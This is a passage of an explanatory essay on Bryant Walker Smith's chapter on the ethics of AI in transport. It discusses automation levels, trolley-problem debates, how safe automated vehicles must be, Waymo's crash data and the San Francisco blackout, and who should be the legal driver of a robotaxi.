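# Bryant Walker Smith's "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Transport"

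## What is the chapter, and why does it start with transport?

"Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Transport" is a chapter by Bryant Walker Smith, an American law professor who also trained as an engineer. It uses automated driving as an example to raise moral questions about artificial intelligence (AI) in transport more widely. It is chapter 35 of 44 in Dubber, Pasquale and Das's *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* (2020) and the first in the handbook's last part, on cases and applications.

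In their *Editors' Preface* (2020), Dubber, Pasquale and Das explain that this part of the book should move from specific applications to fundamentals, without treating any application in isolation. They approached contributors in the summer of 2018 and signed the preface in August 2019, so Smith was probably writing in the year or so after March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

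Smith came to the subject from transport, having taken a degree in civil engineering and worked as a transportation engineer before law school, according to the *Bryant Walker Smith* page of Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (CIS). Smith now teaches law at the University of South Carolina, with a courtesy post in engineering, and in 2012 taught the first law course on automated driving. Smith has also advised cities, national governments and the United Nations, testified before the US Senate Commerce Committee, drafted a model state law on automated driving and co-written the industry's standard classification of driving automation. Smith had therefore helped to write some of the rules that the chapter discusses.

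The chapter begins with ethics and transport in general. It then discusses four issues, which Smith lists on *Publications*, his web page of short summaries, as the tension between technological and policy solutions, the consequences of safety expectations, the choice between human and computer authority, and power among individuals, governments and companies. It ends with the question of whether the companies behind the technology deserve trust. According to the handbook's index, about the first three of the chapter's fourteen pages cover transport at large, before Smith turns to automated driving.

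### Transport ethics before AI

The preamble takes up three of the chapter's fourteen pages, a large share. Dubber and colleagues index the ride-hailing services Lyft and UberX on the chapter's second page. They index racial segregation and net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should carry all traffic on equal terms) on the third. These entries suggest that the preamble discusses who gets to use a network, and on what terms.

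The handbook's online companion, C4eJournal's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Transport*, also supports this. It is an annotated reading list for the chapter, with asterisks beside a few titles. The asterisks may mark Smith's own choices, since each handbook chapter ends with a bibliography of about ten titles, but this is a guess. Three of the starred works have little or nothing to do with AI.

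One is Robert Caro's *The Power Broker* (1974), a biography of Robert Moses, the official who shaped much of New York's road network and public housing in the twentieth century. In its most famous story, Caro reports that Moses had the bridges over the parkways to the Long Island beaches built too low for buses, which kept out poorer New Yorkers, many of them Black, who did not own cars. Historians have since disputed the motive, partly because the parkways were closed to buses anyway. Whatever the motive, people without cars could not use the parkways, and no algorithm was involved.

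Richard Rothstein's *The Color of Law* (2017) extends the point from one official to a whole system. Rothstein argues that deliberate government policy, more than private prejudice or differences in wealth, segregated American neighbourhoods, and that the effects persist in gaps in wealth and schooling between Black and white Americans. Where people live determines what they need from transport. If policy put some of them far from work and good schools, planners who design roads and bus timetables without questioning that pattern build on the injustice.

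Frank Douma's 2004 report for Minnesota's transportation department, *Using ITS to Better Serve Diverse Populations*, is closer to the chapter's subject than Caro's or Rothstein's work. "ITS" means intelligent transportation systems, an older term for sensors, communications and computing on roads and public transport. According to C4eJournal's summary, Douma observed that planning centred on the private car and so failed people who could not get or use one. He then gathered demographic and survey data on who stood to gain most from the new systems. Douma thus began with the travellers and asked what the technology could do for them, whereas writing about automated vehicles often starts with the technology.

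The pattern has continued since these books were published. In a recording from The Overhead Wire, a transport news outlet, the law professor Greg Shill said that 60% of US transit riders are people of color. He also said that outside a handful of cities, public transit has shrunk to a minimal safety net, while roads have ample funding and bipartisan support.

This history won't help an engineer write braking software, but it shows that today's roads are not a neutral baseline. A company that promises to make driving safer and easier is promising to improve a system that already serves some people much better than others, and the improvement may or may not reach the people it serves badly. An automated vehicle could greatly help someone who is blind or too frail to drive. Papa and Ferreira (2018), in another work on the companion's list, conclude that the technology could improve access or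 seriously worsen it, depending on decisions not yet made.

### What counts as automated driving

In public discussion, "self-driving" refers to very different products, and the ethical questions change with the product. The usual reference is J3016, a technical document from the engineering standards body SAE International. Smith co-wrote the document, which sorts driving automation into six levels.

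| Level | Who does what | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person drives. The vehicle may give warnings or step in for a moment. | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | The vehicle either steers or controls speed. The person does the rest and watches the road. | Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead |
| 2 | The vehicle steers and controls speed. The person still watches the road. | Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", as of 2025 |
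| 3 | The vehicle does all the driving in certain conditions. The person may look away but must take over on request. | A motorway traffic-jam system that lets the driver watch a film |
| 4 | The vehicle does all the driving in certain conditions and can reach a safe stop without anyone's help. | A robotaxi, which carries paying passengers with no human driver on board |
| 5 | The vehicle does all the driving wherever a person could. | None yet |

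At levels 1 and 2, driver assistance systems steer, brake or accelerate, but a person must still watch the road. From level 3 up, the vehicle can do all the driving for at least part of a trip with nobody watching, which makes it an automated vehicle (AV).

The levels describe how driving is divided between the person and the system, not how capable the vehicle is. A level 4 shuttle may only circle a campus at walking pace, while a level 2 car may cross a continent under its owner's supervision. The most important line for ethics and law is between levels 2 and 3, because at level 3 a person may stop paying attention. Companies have a commercial reason to blur this line. In a 2025 article, Smith objected to Tesla's use of "Full Self-Driving" for a driver assistance system, and documented a broad consensus among developers and regulators, including Tesla, that "self-driving" means the user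 does not need to pay attention.

Even the people who wrote the levels find some cases hard to classify. A slide in Smith's undated talk *Automation* describes a vehicle that comes upon a crash site and stops in its lane. Someone at a monitoring centre sketches a path around the obstruction, and the vehicle follows it using its own sensors. Smith asks whether this is level 3 or level 4, and whether there is a remote driver. The vehicle stopped by itself, which looks like level 4, but it could not continue without a person. Whether that person was driving or only advising matters a good deal if the sketched path leads the vehicle into a police officer.

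### The trolley problem

Most people who asked about the ethics of AVs asked instead whom the car should kill. The question comes from the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley is heading for five people on the track, and someone can steer it onto another track where it will kill one. In the AV version, the car can't stop because the brakes have failed or the obstacle is too close, and the software must either let it hit a group of pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger.

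Psychologists and governments both took up these dilemmas. Bonnefon and colleagues (2016) ran six surveys, which C4eJournal summarises. Participants approved of AVs that would sacrifice a passenger to save more people, but did not want to ride in one, and they disapproved of regulations that would require such programming. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that such regulations could lead to more deaths by putting people off a safer technology. In 2017, the German transport ministry's ethics commission published twenty guidelines, another starred item on the companion's list. One of them forbids software to choose between potential victims by age, sex or other personal features.

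In a 2015 post for Stanford CIS, Smith recalled that in late 2014 journalists, regulators and academics asked the "who to kill" question more than any other, and that an influential working group had briefly listed the trolley problem among the most significant barriers to full automation. Smith granted that dilemmas were relevant but thought them "overhyped". The post, which also appeared on Robohub as *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley*, ends by proposing that the software be given weighted general rules for emergencies, such as slowing down, avoiding people and staying in the lane. Such rules will sometimes produce a worse outcome than a perfect moral calculation would, but Smith accepted those failures in order to get the larger safety benefits sooner.

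As Smith summarises it, the law review article "The Trolley and the Pinto" (2017) criticises the way people have applied the trolley problem to driving and proposes a version based on risk instead of harm. In the classic case every outcome is certain, so whoever pulls the lever knows which person will die. A driver almost never knows that much and controls only the probabilities of various harms, moment by moment. The standard way to weigh an action is to multiply the probability of each harm by its severity and add up the results.

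An invented example shows the difference. An AV is overtaking a cyclist on a narrow road with traffic coming the other way. Moving left protects the cyclist and exposes the passenger; moving right does the reverse. Suppose the software can choose among three positions with these chances of serious injury, per million passes:

| Position | Risk to cyclist | Risk to passenger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
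| A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 10 |

No one here is certain to be hurt, and nearly every pass is uneventful. But a fleet will overtake cyclists many millions of times, so the choice of position will eventually determine who gets hurt. Minimizing total injuries means choosing A, which puts all the risk on the cyclist. Minimizing the highest individual risk means choosing B, which causes two more injuries per million passes than A. Comparing only how equal the risks are gives no reason to prefer B to C, although C is worse for both people. Geisslinger and colleagues (2021), whose article is also on the companion's list, examined these three approaches and found cases where each goes wrong. They proposed a weighted combination, which requires someone to choose the weights.

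Smith anticipated this in his 2017 article, where he concedes that a risk-based approach may still require companies to program value judgments. The Ford Pinto case shows how the public can react to such judgments. The Pinto was a small car of the 1970s with a fuel tank that could rupture and burn when another car struck it from behind. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a badly burned teenager, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. People remembered a Ford memo that compared the cost of a safety improvement with its benefit. The cost was $11 per vehicle, or about $137 million in all. The benefit was about $49.5 million, counting 180 avoided deaths at $200,000 each plus avoided burns and vehicle damage. The memo in fact dealt with fuel leaks in rollovers across the whole US vehicle fleet, and Ford had prepared it for federal regulators, who used the same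 kind of arithmetic themselves. People still saw a company that had put a dollar value on burned customers and decided not to spend the money to protect them.

An AV developer is even more exposed, because its software can leave a record of having valued one life over another. A human driver who swerves badly leaves no such record. The developer's record may have been written months before the crash by people with time to think, and a plaintiff's lawyer will read it aloud. Smith warns that such judgments could inflame juries and the public, and calls for an appropriately focused public discussion of them. Without that discussion, the safest legal course for a company may be to avoid writing its trade-offs down. That would be bad for safety and hard to reconcile with the openness that Smith elsewhere asks of a trustworthy company.

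The best-known defence of the trolley cases, Keeling's "Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles" (2020), came out in the same year as the handbook. Keeling rejects four arguments against them, which C4eJournal sets out: that such scenarios are unlikely, that they leave out morally important features of real crashes, that they impose principles from the top down on software that learns from the bottom up, and that they ask the wrong question about which values to program.

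The second of these is close to Smith's complaint about certainty and risk, and Keeling's side has the better argument on this point. In the cyclist example, whether to accept two extra injuries per million passes so that one person doesn't carry all the danger is a question about fairness between people, and the probabilities do not answer it. A case with certain outcomes isolates that question, which is the purpose of a thought experiment. The argument about learning software is weak for a similar reason, since engineers who train a system on data must still decide what behaviour to reward and which tests it has to pass.

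Smith's 2015 complaint still stands, though, because it was mostly about proportion. A thought experiment can be sound philosophy and still take up too much of a regulator's time. Himmelreich (2018) argued that everyday driving deserves the attention instead, because its choices recur on an enormous scale. Martinho and colleagues (2021) compared the concerns of the AV industry with those of academics and found that companies avoided the dramatic dilemmas and worried about safety, accountability and legal liability. Philosophers have not settled the matter, and *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) still examines whether the comparison helps anyone interested in real crashes.

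Smith then turned to qualities a regulator could test. A 2021 article with Julian De Freitas and others, which Smith lists as *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Commonsense Tests for Automated Vehicles*, proposes checking whether an AV's behaviour is safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable. An examiner can look for these qualities at an ordinary junction. Stanford CIS had already carried Smith's version of the fundamental ethical question in 2015. Tens of thousands of people die on US roads every year, and AVs may one day reduce that number, but getting there will also involve crashes and deaths. Smith asked how society should balance caution against urgency.

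## Is automation the right answer to road deaths, and how safe must it be?

Road deaths call for urgent action, but not necessarily for automation, because governments already know other ways to reduce them. The *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* (2026), given to the US Senate Commerce Committee in February, makes this point by comparing the United States with countries of similar wealth. About 100 people die on American roads each day. Per mile, driving in the United States is twice as dangerous as in Canada or Australia, and a South Carolinian like Smith is ten times more likely to die in a crash than someone in the United Kingdom. Smith noted that none of these other countries has a large fleet of AVs.

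The tenfold figure is the weaker comparison. It seems to count deaths per person, so it partly reflects how much people drive in South Carolina, which is also one of the deadliest states. The per-mile figure is enough to support the argument. If the United States matched Canada's rate, about 50 fewer people would die each day, or some 18,000 a year, without any AVs.

### Technological and policy solutions

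The policies that would reduce road deaths are well known. In *Regulating Robotaxis*, Smith and Wansley (2026) list consistent automated enforcement of the traffic rules that matter for safety, insurance minimums that reflect the real cost of injuries, and fuel and parking prices that cover the harm and land involved. Vehicle standards also matter. In *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* (2026), Smith told senators that new cars in the European Union must meet many safety requirements that do not apply to new American cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency responsible, routinely misses Congress's deadlines for new standards.

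Automation is attractive partly because it seems to avoid these fights by reducing deaths without making anyone slow down or pay more. Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, argue that promoters present full automation as the sole solution to road deaths, and that claims about lives saved draw attention away from alternatives. Those claims usually start from the statistic that human error causes more than 90% of crashes. Even if that is right, replacing the human is not the only remedy. A driver who fails to notice a pedestrian makes the same mistake at 20 miles an hour as at 45, but the pedestrian is much more likely to survive at 20.

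Americans have had decades to adopt the alternatives to automation and mostly haven't. About 92% of US households have a motor vehicle, and Smith and Wansley doubt that those households would welcome the cost. Drawing on Smith's handbook chapter, they suggest using AVs to get such policies adopted. AVs are not yet politically entrenched, and so far companies have deployed them in fleets. A legislature can regulate a few fleet owners more easily than tens of millions of drivers, and fewer voters will resent it.

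Some states have already done this with insurance. South Carolina requires ordinary drivers to carry only $25,000 of cover for one person's injuries, while Nevada has required $5 million from companies that test AVs. Smith and Wansley warn that the opportunity is brief. Uber established itself before many cities could enforce their existing rules or write new ones, and robotaxis could do the same.

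I don't think this fully answers Bailey and Erickson, because a rule that applies only to robotaxis does nothing about a drunk driver in a pickup truck.

### More travel, and who pays for it

Automation could also increase the amount of driving. In a 2012 article, "Managing Autonomous Transportation Demand", Smith warned that this extra travel could undermine claims about lower congestion and emissions. A trip takes time and effort as well as money, and automation may reduce all three. A commuter who can sleep on the way may accept a house an hour further out. Traffic engineers call the additional travel induced demand. Robotaxis also add empty trips. Smith and Wansley report that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company and the US market leader, runs its San Francisco vehicles without passengers more than 40% of the time. Drivers of private cars also add travel when they circle in search of parking.

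Works in Progress' *Escaping the Ogallala trap* compares AVs to the pumps that let farmers overdraw an American aquifer, and predicts total gridlock unless governments charge for using the roads. That is a bold forecast, but even a much smaller increase in travel would matter for safety. If AVs are 10% safer per mile but people respond by travelling 11% more, the gain disappears, and if they travel 20% more, deaths rise by 8%. If AVs are 90% safer, travel would have to grow tenfold to cancel the benefit.

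The usual remedy is to make people pay for the costs that they impose on others, which economists call externalities. But every kind of vehicle imposes some, and a charge on one kind pushes people toward the rest. Smith and Wansley therefore put the options in order of preference:

1. Charge all ways of travelling for the costs they impose.
2. If that isn't possible, charge all motor vehicles.
3. Failing that, charge motor vehicles in fleets.
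4. Failing that, charge AVs.
5. As a last resort, charge robotaxis alone.

They also want the burden on each way of travelling to rise automatically with its share of the market.

Smith and Wansley want to avoid a congestion tax like San Francisco's. It takes up to 3.25% of the fare from someone riding alone in a petrol ride-hailing car, and 1.5% from someone in an electric or shared one. People who drive their own cars downtown pay nothing. Smith and Wansley prefer charges for using crowded streets, like the one New York introduced in January 2025, together with variable tolls and market prices for parking. A tax per mile, adjusted for weight, might eventually pay for wear on the roads. But they doubt that Americans would let their cars be tracked continuously so that the price could change with demand. Governments could return the revenue to households, so that someone who drives an average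 amount roughly breaks even.

In Vital City's *On what conditions should New York welcome robotaxis?*, written for a general audience, the two authors add a per-mile fee on all vehicles for hire while they travel between rides. Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter* would start with a mileage fee on commercial AV fleets, because their operators already record every mile. That fee is near the bottom of Smith and Wansley's list, but it may be the most a legislature will pass.

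Smith told the senators the principle behind the list and cited the handbook chapter for it. The principle is that regulation of automated driving should not unfairly favour conventional driving, and regulation of shared vehicles should not unfairly favour personal ones. If a city charges robotaxis five dollars a trip and private cars nothing, some passengers will go back to driving themselves. The streets will be about as crowded as before, and they will be more dangerous if the robotaxis drove more safely than those passengers do.

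A federal advisory committee that Smith vice-chaired argued for holding conventional driving to the same standards as automated driving, not for treating AVs leniently. The committee admitted that equal standards might be politically impossible. Equal treatment also has limits. In answer to a question about disability, Smith pointed out that robotaxis might replace public transport that has to meet stricter access requirements. Robotaxis would then need access rules of their own, with all taxpayers or road users sharing the cost.

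The rest of *Regulating Robotaxis* deals with what happens if the service succeeds. A larger fleet can reach passengers sooner and drive fewer empty miles, so one company could dominate a city. Smith and Wansley would let competitors enter freely, ban lock-in contracts and give riders access to competing networks in one place. They would also require equal fares for everyone requesting the same trip at the same time, and enough vehicles for an emergency. They expect people to give up their cars more readily if a company can't exploit them afterwards. But they leave crash injuries out of their analysis of external costs, so the plan does not settle how safe an AV must be.

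### The cost of waiting

People are exposed to bad vehicles if the safety requirement is too low, but a requirement that is too strict may leave them with bad drivers for longer. In *The Enemy of Good*, written for RAND, an American research organisation, Kalra and Groves (2017) estimated how delay would affect road deaths. They compared allowing AVs on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

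Their model counts road deaths each year in a future with AVs and a future without them. As RAND explains, it does not predict how fast people will adopt AVs or how fast the vehicles will improve. The user supplies those assumptions, along with the growth in travel and the changing safety of conventional cars. Kalra and Groves ran 500 combinations. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of them:

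| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Year AVs go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average human | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early case, the vehicles improve until they are about 90% safer than human drivers in 2035. The two cases differ by about 520,000 lives. Early introduction saved more lives in the short term in most of the 500 scenarios and in the long term in all of them.

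The result probably holds in every scenario largely because all the scenarios assume that the AV is already safer than a human driver when it goes on sale and then improves. Each mile driven by an AV instead of a human therefore saves lives on average, so waiting could save more lives only if it led to much faster adoption or improvement later. RAND expects the opposite, because the software improves with driving experience and more vehicles on the road provide more of it.

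Kalra thought the right safety threshold probably lay somewhere between slightly better than the average human driver and nearly perfect. She did not conclude that regulators should simply allow sales once AVs were 10% safer than that driver, because a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than caution would. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, an AV company, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the report.

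Another reason to hesitate is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or asleep. The average car on American roads is also more than twelve years old, so moving trips into newer conventional cars would save lives even without automation. The early scenario also assumes that, without AVs, growing travel brings more deaths. If the United States instead adopted the policies of safer countries, AVs would have fewer deaths left to prevent, which is Bailey and Erickson's complaint applied to the scenario's numbers.

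An automated vehicle's safety is also hard to measure. The argument in *The Enemy of Good* depends on the vehicle actually being 10% safer than human drivers, but RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell. Even the death rate from human driving varies considerably from place to place. A developer that aims for 10% better but overestimates its system's safety by 20% has released a vehicle that is less safe than a human driver. *The case for AVs being 10 to 100 times safer* (2023), a post on the Safe Autonomy blog, argues for a large margin because of this uncertainty.

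Neither of RAND's scenarios happened. Consumers could not buy such a vehicle in 2020, and regulators did not keep AVs off the road until they were nearly perfect. Companies instead put limited fleets into selected cities, where they could gather experience and withdraw the vehicles if something went wrong. That seems a better policy than either scenario, though it gathers evidence slowly.

### What the mileage can prove

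Deaths are rare per mile, even on American roads. Take a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the US figure for 2013, and suppose that an AV is exactly as dangerous. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate *r*, the chance of driving *m* miles without one is e^(−*rm*). To be 95% confident that the AV is no worse than human drivers, its developer needs enough death-free miles to bring that chance down to 5%:

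*m* = −ln(0.05) ÷ *r* = 2.996 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A single death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. The death counts even if another driver caused it, because the death rate for human drivers includes deaths regardless of fault.

Waymo had driven about 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026, which would be too few to meet the requirement even if nobody had died. Smith and Wansley use a higher human rate of 1.33 fatal collisions per 100 million miles, which lowers the requirement to about 225 million miles. They also think it is too early to draw conclusions about fatal crashes.

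Proving a 10% improvement is far harder. Over 25 billion miles, human drivers would be involved in about 270 deaths at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and AVs that were 10% safer would be involved in about 245. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in twenty. So it would take about 125 times Waymo's total mileage to confirm that a vehicle had met the lowest threshold in the RAND study. A regulator can't demand that proof before deployment, because gathering it would require an enormous deployment.

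Less serious crashes are much more common, so they can be used to compare robotaxis with human drivers sooner. So far the evidence favours robotaxis, although most of it comes from Waymo. In a peer-reviewed article in 2025, Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million of its miles with human driving in similar conditions and found significantly fewer crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag. In *Written Testimony* to the Senate, Waymo's chief safety officer, Peña (2026), reported company figures showing ten times fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries, twelve times fewer that injured a pedestrian, and five times fewer that injured anyone. An earlier analysis by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25 million miles and estimated reductions of 88% in property damage claims and 92% in bodily injury claims.

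An independent 2024 study by Chen and Shladover, which Smith and Wansley also cite, found a much smaller difference. In San Francisco, Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million miles and Uber drivers had 15.5. The true gap was probably wider, because the study counted crashes of all kinds, and the law requires AV companies to report crashes that human drivers often leave unreported.

Smith and Wansley note that Waymo's data are self-reported and its human benchmarks are open to dispute, but they don't doubt the direction of the results for routine driving. They worry about unusual situations. Robotaxis have driven around stopped school buses, entered flooded roads and hit a telephone pole. Every vehicle in a fleet runs essentially the same software, so a fault in one is usually present in all of them. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's vehicles sent remote assistants more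 requests for help at dark traffic lights than the assistants could handle, and the vehicles blocked streets.

The formula assumes that deaths are independent, but a fault shared by a whole fleet could cause several at once. It also assumes a constant death rate, but each software update changes how the vehicles drive, so two hundred million miles are good evidence about the software versions that drove them and weaker evidence about later versions. Smith and Wansley want companies to report crashes and mileage from everywhere they operate and to share video of serious crashes, because NHTSA lets them redact important details.

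### Smith's tests of "safe enough"

Because mileage can't establish in advance whether an automated vehicle is safe enough, Smith proposes one test before deployment and others after a failure, in slides for a 2019 talk, *The Trustworthy Automated Driving Company*. Before deployment, the public should have reasonable confidence that the developer is worthy of trust. Waymo can point to an audit of its safety case programme by the testing company TÜV SÜD. A safety case is a developer's reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that its system is reasonably safe. The audit found that the programme met industry standards, but it did not measure how often the vehicles will crash, and even an honest and careful company can be wrong about its product.

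Smith sets three conditions that a system must meet after a failure. It must be at least as safe as a human in the manoeuvre that went wrong, at least as safe as a comparable system, and safer than the last system to fail. Because the comparison with a human covers the specific manoeuvre, a good average does not excuse a vehicle that is bad at left turns. The last condition requires companies to learn from each other's failures. After a robotaxi from Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian in 2023, Smith assumed that every developer would make its vehicles able to detect someone underneath. Waymo vehicles later killed a cat and then a dog, and Smith told senators that the circumstances suggested not every developer had done so.

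In January 2026 a Waymo vehicle hit and injured a child in Santa Monica, California. *Tesla, Waymo defend autonomous vehicle safety as Congress weighs federal standards* (Madden, 2026) reports that Peña, defending the system to the Senate, said that according to Waymo's internal analysis it "would have reacted faster" than an attentive human driver. If so, the system partly meets the comparison with a human driver, but safe driving takes more than fast reactions. A careful driver who sees parked cars that could hide a child slows down before anyone steps out. To judge the whole manoeuvre, an outside investigator would need to know the vehicle's speed on approach, when the child became visible, and what Waymo assumed a hypothetical human driver would have done.

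Peña's statement includes no comparison with another company's AV. An investigator could make one by simulating the same scene with a competitor's software, but companies have commercial reasons to keep the necessary data and software private.

Smith's slides do not say how similar an earlier failure must be for an AV to count as the last system to fail. It could be the last AV to hit a child, or the last one to hit anybody. Peña told the senators that Waymo had already changed its software after its recent incidents, which is the right kind of response. Waymo could show whether the new version is safer in this situation by running it through the Santa Monica scene and publishing the result.

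## Who controls an automated vehicle, and why should anyone trust them?

The third issue in Smith's chapter is whether humans or computers should have authority. Waymo can change its software to alter which decisions its vehicles make alone and which they refer to people. Many people would give a human the final say, because a person can notice when a machine has made an absurd mistake. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly distrusted a computer warning of incoming American missiles, and he may have prevented a nuclear war.

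### When human authority is the danger

Smith (2016), in *Controlling Humans and Machines*, warned against turning that instinct into a rule. The article discusses the "meaningful human control" that some campaigners want people to keep over weapons. At a minimum, they want a person to have adequate information, actively launch each attack and be accountable for the result. Smith asked how this principle would affect machines that restrain people, such as a gun that fires only for its owner or a bomb that deactivates itself near a hospital. If humans are the best judges of when to use force, such devices look almost as suspect as a robot that kills on its own. Smith argued that the principle resists the myth that technology is infallible but entrenches "the myth of individual infallibility".

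Smith's everyday example is that manufacturers could build cars that cannot exceed a set speed, or that won't start if the driver is drunk or not wearing a seatbelt. Few do, although Smith thinks each device could substantially improve safety and would only rarely cause a tragedy. An Ontario truck driver once challenged a law that required a speed limiter on his truck. The court accepted that the limiter could put him in danger in some situations, but upheld the law as reasonable. People can easily picture a driver who needs to accelerate out of danger, but those who survive because trucks go slower never learn that the lower speed saved them.

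International law likewise favors the driver. Two road traffic treaties require drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. Governments amended one of them so that a driver who can override or switch off an automated system still counts as able to control the vehicle. Smith found this striking because it protects a driver's power to disable equipment that may be there for safety. The amendment makes an exception for systems that meet international vehicle regulations.

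Smith would instead treat the person and the machine as parts of one system and ask whether it still works when either part fails. One possible design gives each a veto over any action. That makes sense for most weapons, because holding fire is usually the safer mistake. But doing nothing can be dangerous on a road, where the vehicle may be stopped in the middle of a junction.

### The San Francisco outage

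Many of Waymo's vehicles did just that on December 20, 2025, when a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Waymo explained why three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to cross. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and had not adapted them to a larger fleet. Requests backed up during the outage, though the vehicles still crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

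A small shortage of assistants can cause a long queue. Suppose 20 assistants can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. If 50 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by ten vehicles a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 vehicles are waiting, and the newest will wait five minutes for an answer. Five more assistants would have prevented this queue, but a slightly larger surge would still have caused one.

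Waymo (2026) gave the real figures in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the vehicle could not proceed without outside help. Requests began to overwhelm the assistants at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service 55 minutes later. The company cautioned that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, later wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of vehicles.

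More than 96% of the stops ended with the vehicle driving on by itself, but that figure doesn't reflect who was waiting behind them. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times, and at least three vehicles hindered emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and Waymo vehicles blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

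In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith considered three explanations before Waymo published its own. The vehicles might have lost their wireless connection, they might have rejected the assistants' advice, or Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting requests. The third is closest to Waymo's account. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which assistants answer requests also matters. An assistant who takes requests as they arrive may clear a vehicle to move while the one in front of it is still stuck.

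The outage also exposed a gap in the levels of automation that Smith helped write. A level 4 vehicle must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" without human help, but the standard doesn't specify how safe that condition has to be. Smith had been asking for a minimum standard of safety for four years. If a vehicle pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, Smith would arguably call it level 3, whatever its developer claims.

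Waymo can now alert its vehicles to a regional power outage, and they can then cross junctions with dark traffic lights without human confirmation. The company has thus solved a shortage of human help by giving the computer more authority. That is probably right for dark traffic lights, since the vehicles had already crossed so many. It is less obviously right for an earthquake, which may change the roads themselves. Vehicles would then need human judgment more, while the people who could supply it would be harder to reach. Smith told senators that such an event could be many orders of magnitude worse than the outage. The federal advisory committee on which he served had warned a year earlier about AVs, failed traffic signals and overloaded communications.

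### Why Smith calls the company the driver

Waymo made the most important decisions that day, not the vehicles or the remote assistants. It had already decided when a vehicle must ask for help and how many assistants to employ, and it chose when to suspend the service. This supports the central claim of Smith's chapter, that companies, rather than individuals or computers, will drive automated vehicles, acting through human and machine agents. The law already holds companies responsible for much of what their employees do at work, and Smith treats the software the same way. In 2019 slides published by CCMTA, an association of Canadian transport officials, Smith gives a practical reason for naming a single driver: "when everyone is responsible, no one is responsible."

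Smith helped to turn this idea into a model law as reporter, or lead drafter, for the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019). The commission writes model laws that each state may adopt or ignore. Washington State House Office of Program Research's *Bill Analysis* describes one bill to adopt this one. The act covers AVs in ordinary use, but not testing, remote driving or driver assistance systems. It works in three steps:

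1. A company declares to the state that it is an "automated driving provider". Under penalty of perjury, it states that it has sufficient evidence that its system can obey the rules of the road.
2. The provider designates the particular vehicles for which it will be the legal driver.
3. The owner registers the vehicle. The state may register an AV only if a provider has designated it.

A passenger on a completely automated trip needs no driving licence, and if the vehicle speeds, the provider gets the ticket. The provider has to take reasonable steps to obey traffic law. It doesn't break the law merely by building a vehicle that could cross a double yellow line to avoid a fallen cyclist, but it is responsible if the vehicle does break a rule. The state can investigate a provider at any time and withdraw its recognition.

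Under the act, Waymo would have remained the legal driver of a robotaxi frozen at a junction in San Francisco. The act defines a vehicle whose automated system has stopped working as still under automated operation until a human driver deliberately ends it. It also exempts empty AVs from the usual rules against unattended vehicles, unless they unreasonably obstruct other people.

To qualify as a provider, a company must have helped substantially to develop an automated driving system, submitted a safety assessment of one to NHTSA, or registered with NHTSA as a manufacturer. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objected in *Uniform Law Commission Can Improve Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* that this appears to limit fleet ownership and management unnecessarily. The objection is only partly right, because anyone may own a fleet if a qualified company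 agrees to be its driver. But if that company goes out of business or withdraws its designation, the owner can no longer register the vehicle as an AV, and nobody may drive it if it has no steering wheel.

### Power over drivers and everyone else

A company that drives a vehicle also controls its cameras, records and rules of use. Governments already find it hard to say how strictly they want traffic law enforced. *Ideal Enforcement* (Smith, Michael and Ehsani, 2024) examines what could happen once companies and computers can catch almost every violation. It distinguishes perfect enforcement, which punishes every breach, from ideal enforcement, which does the most good for society.

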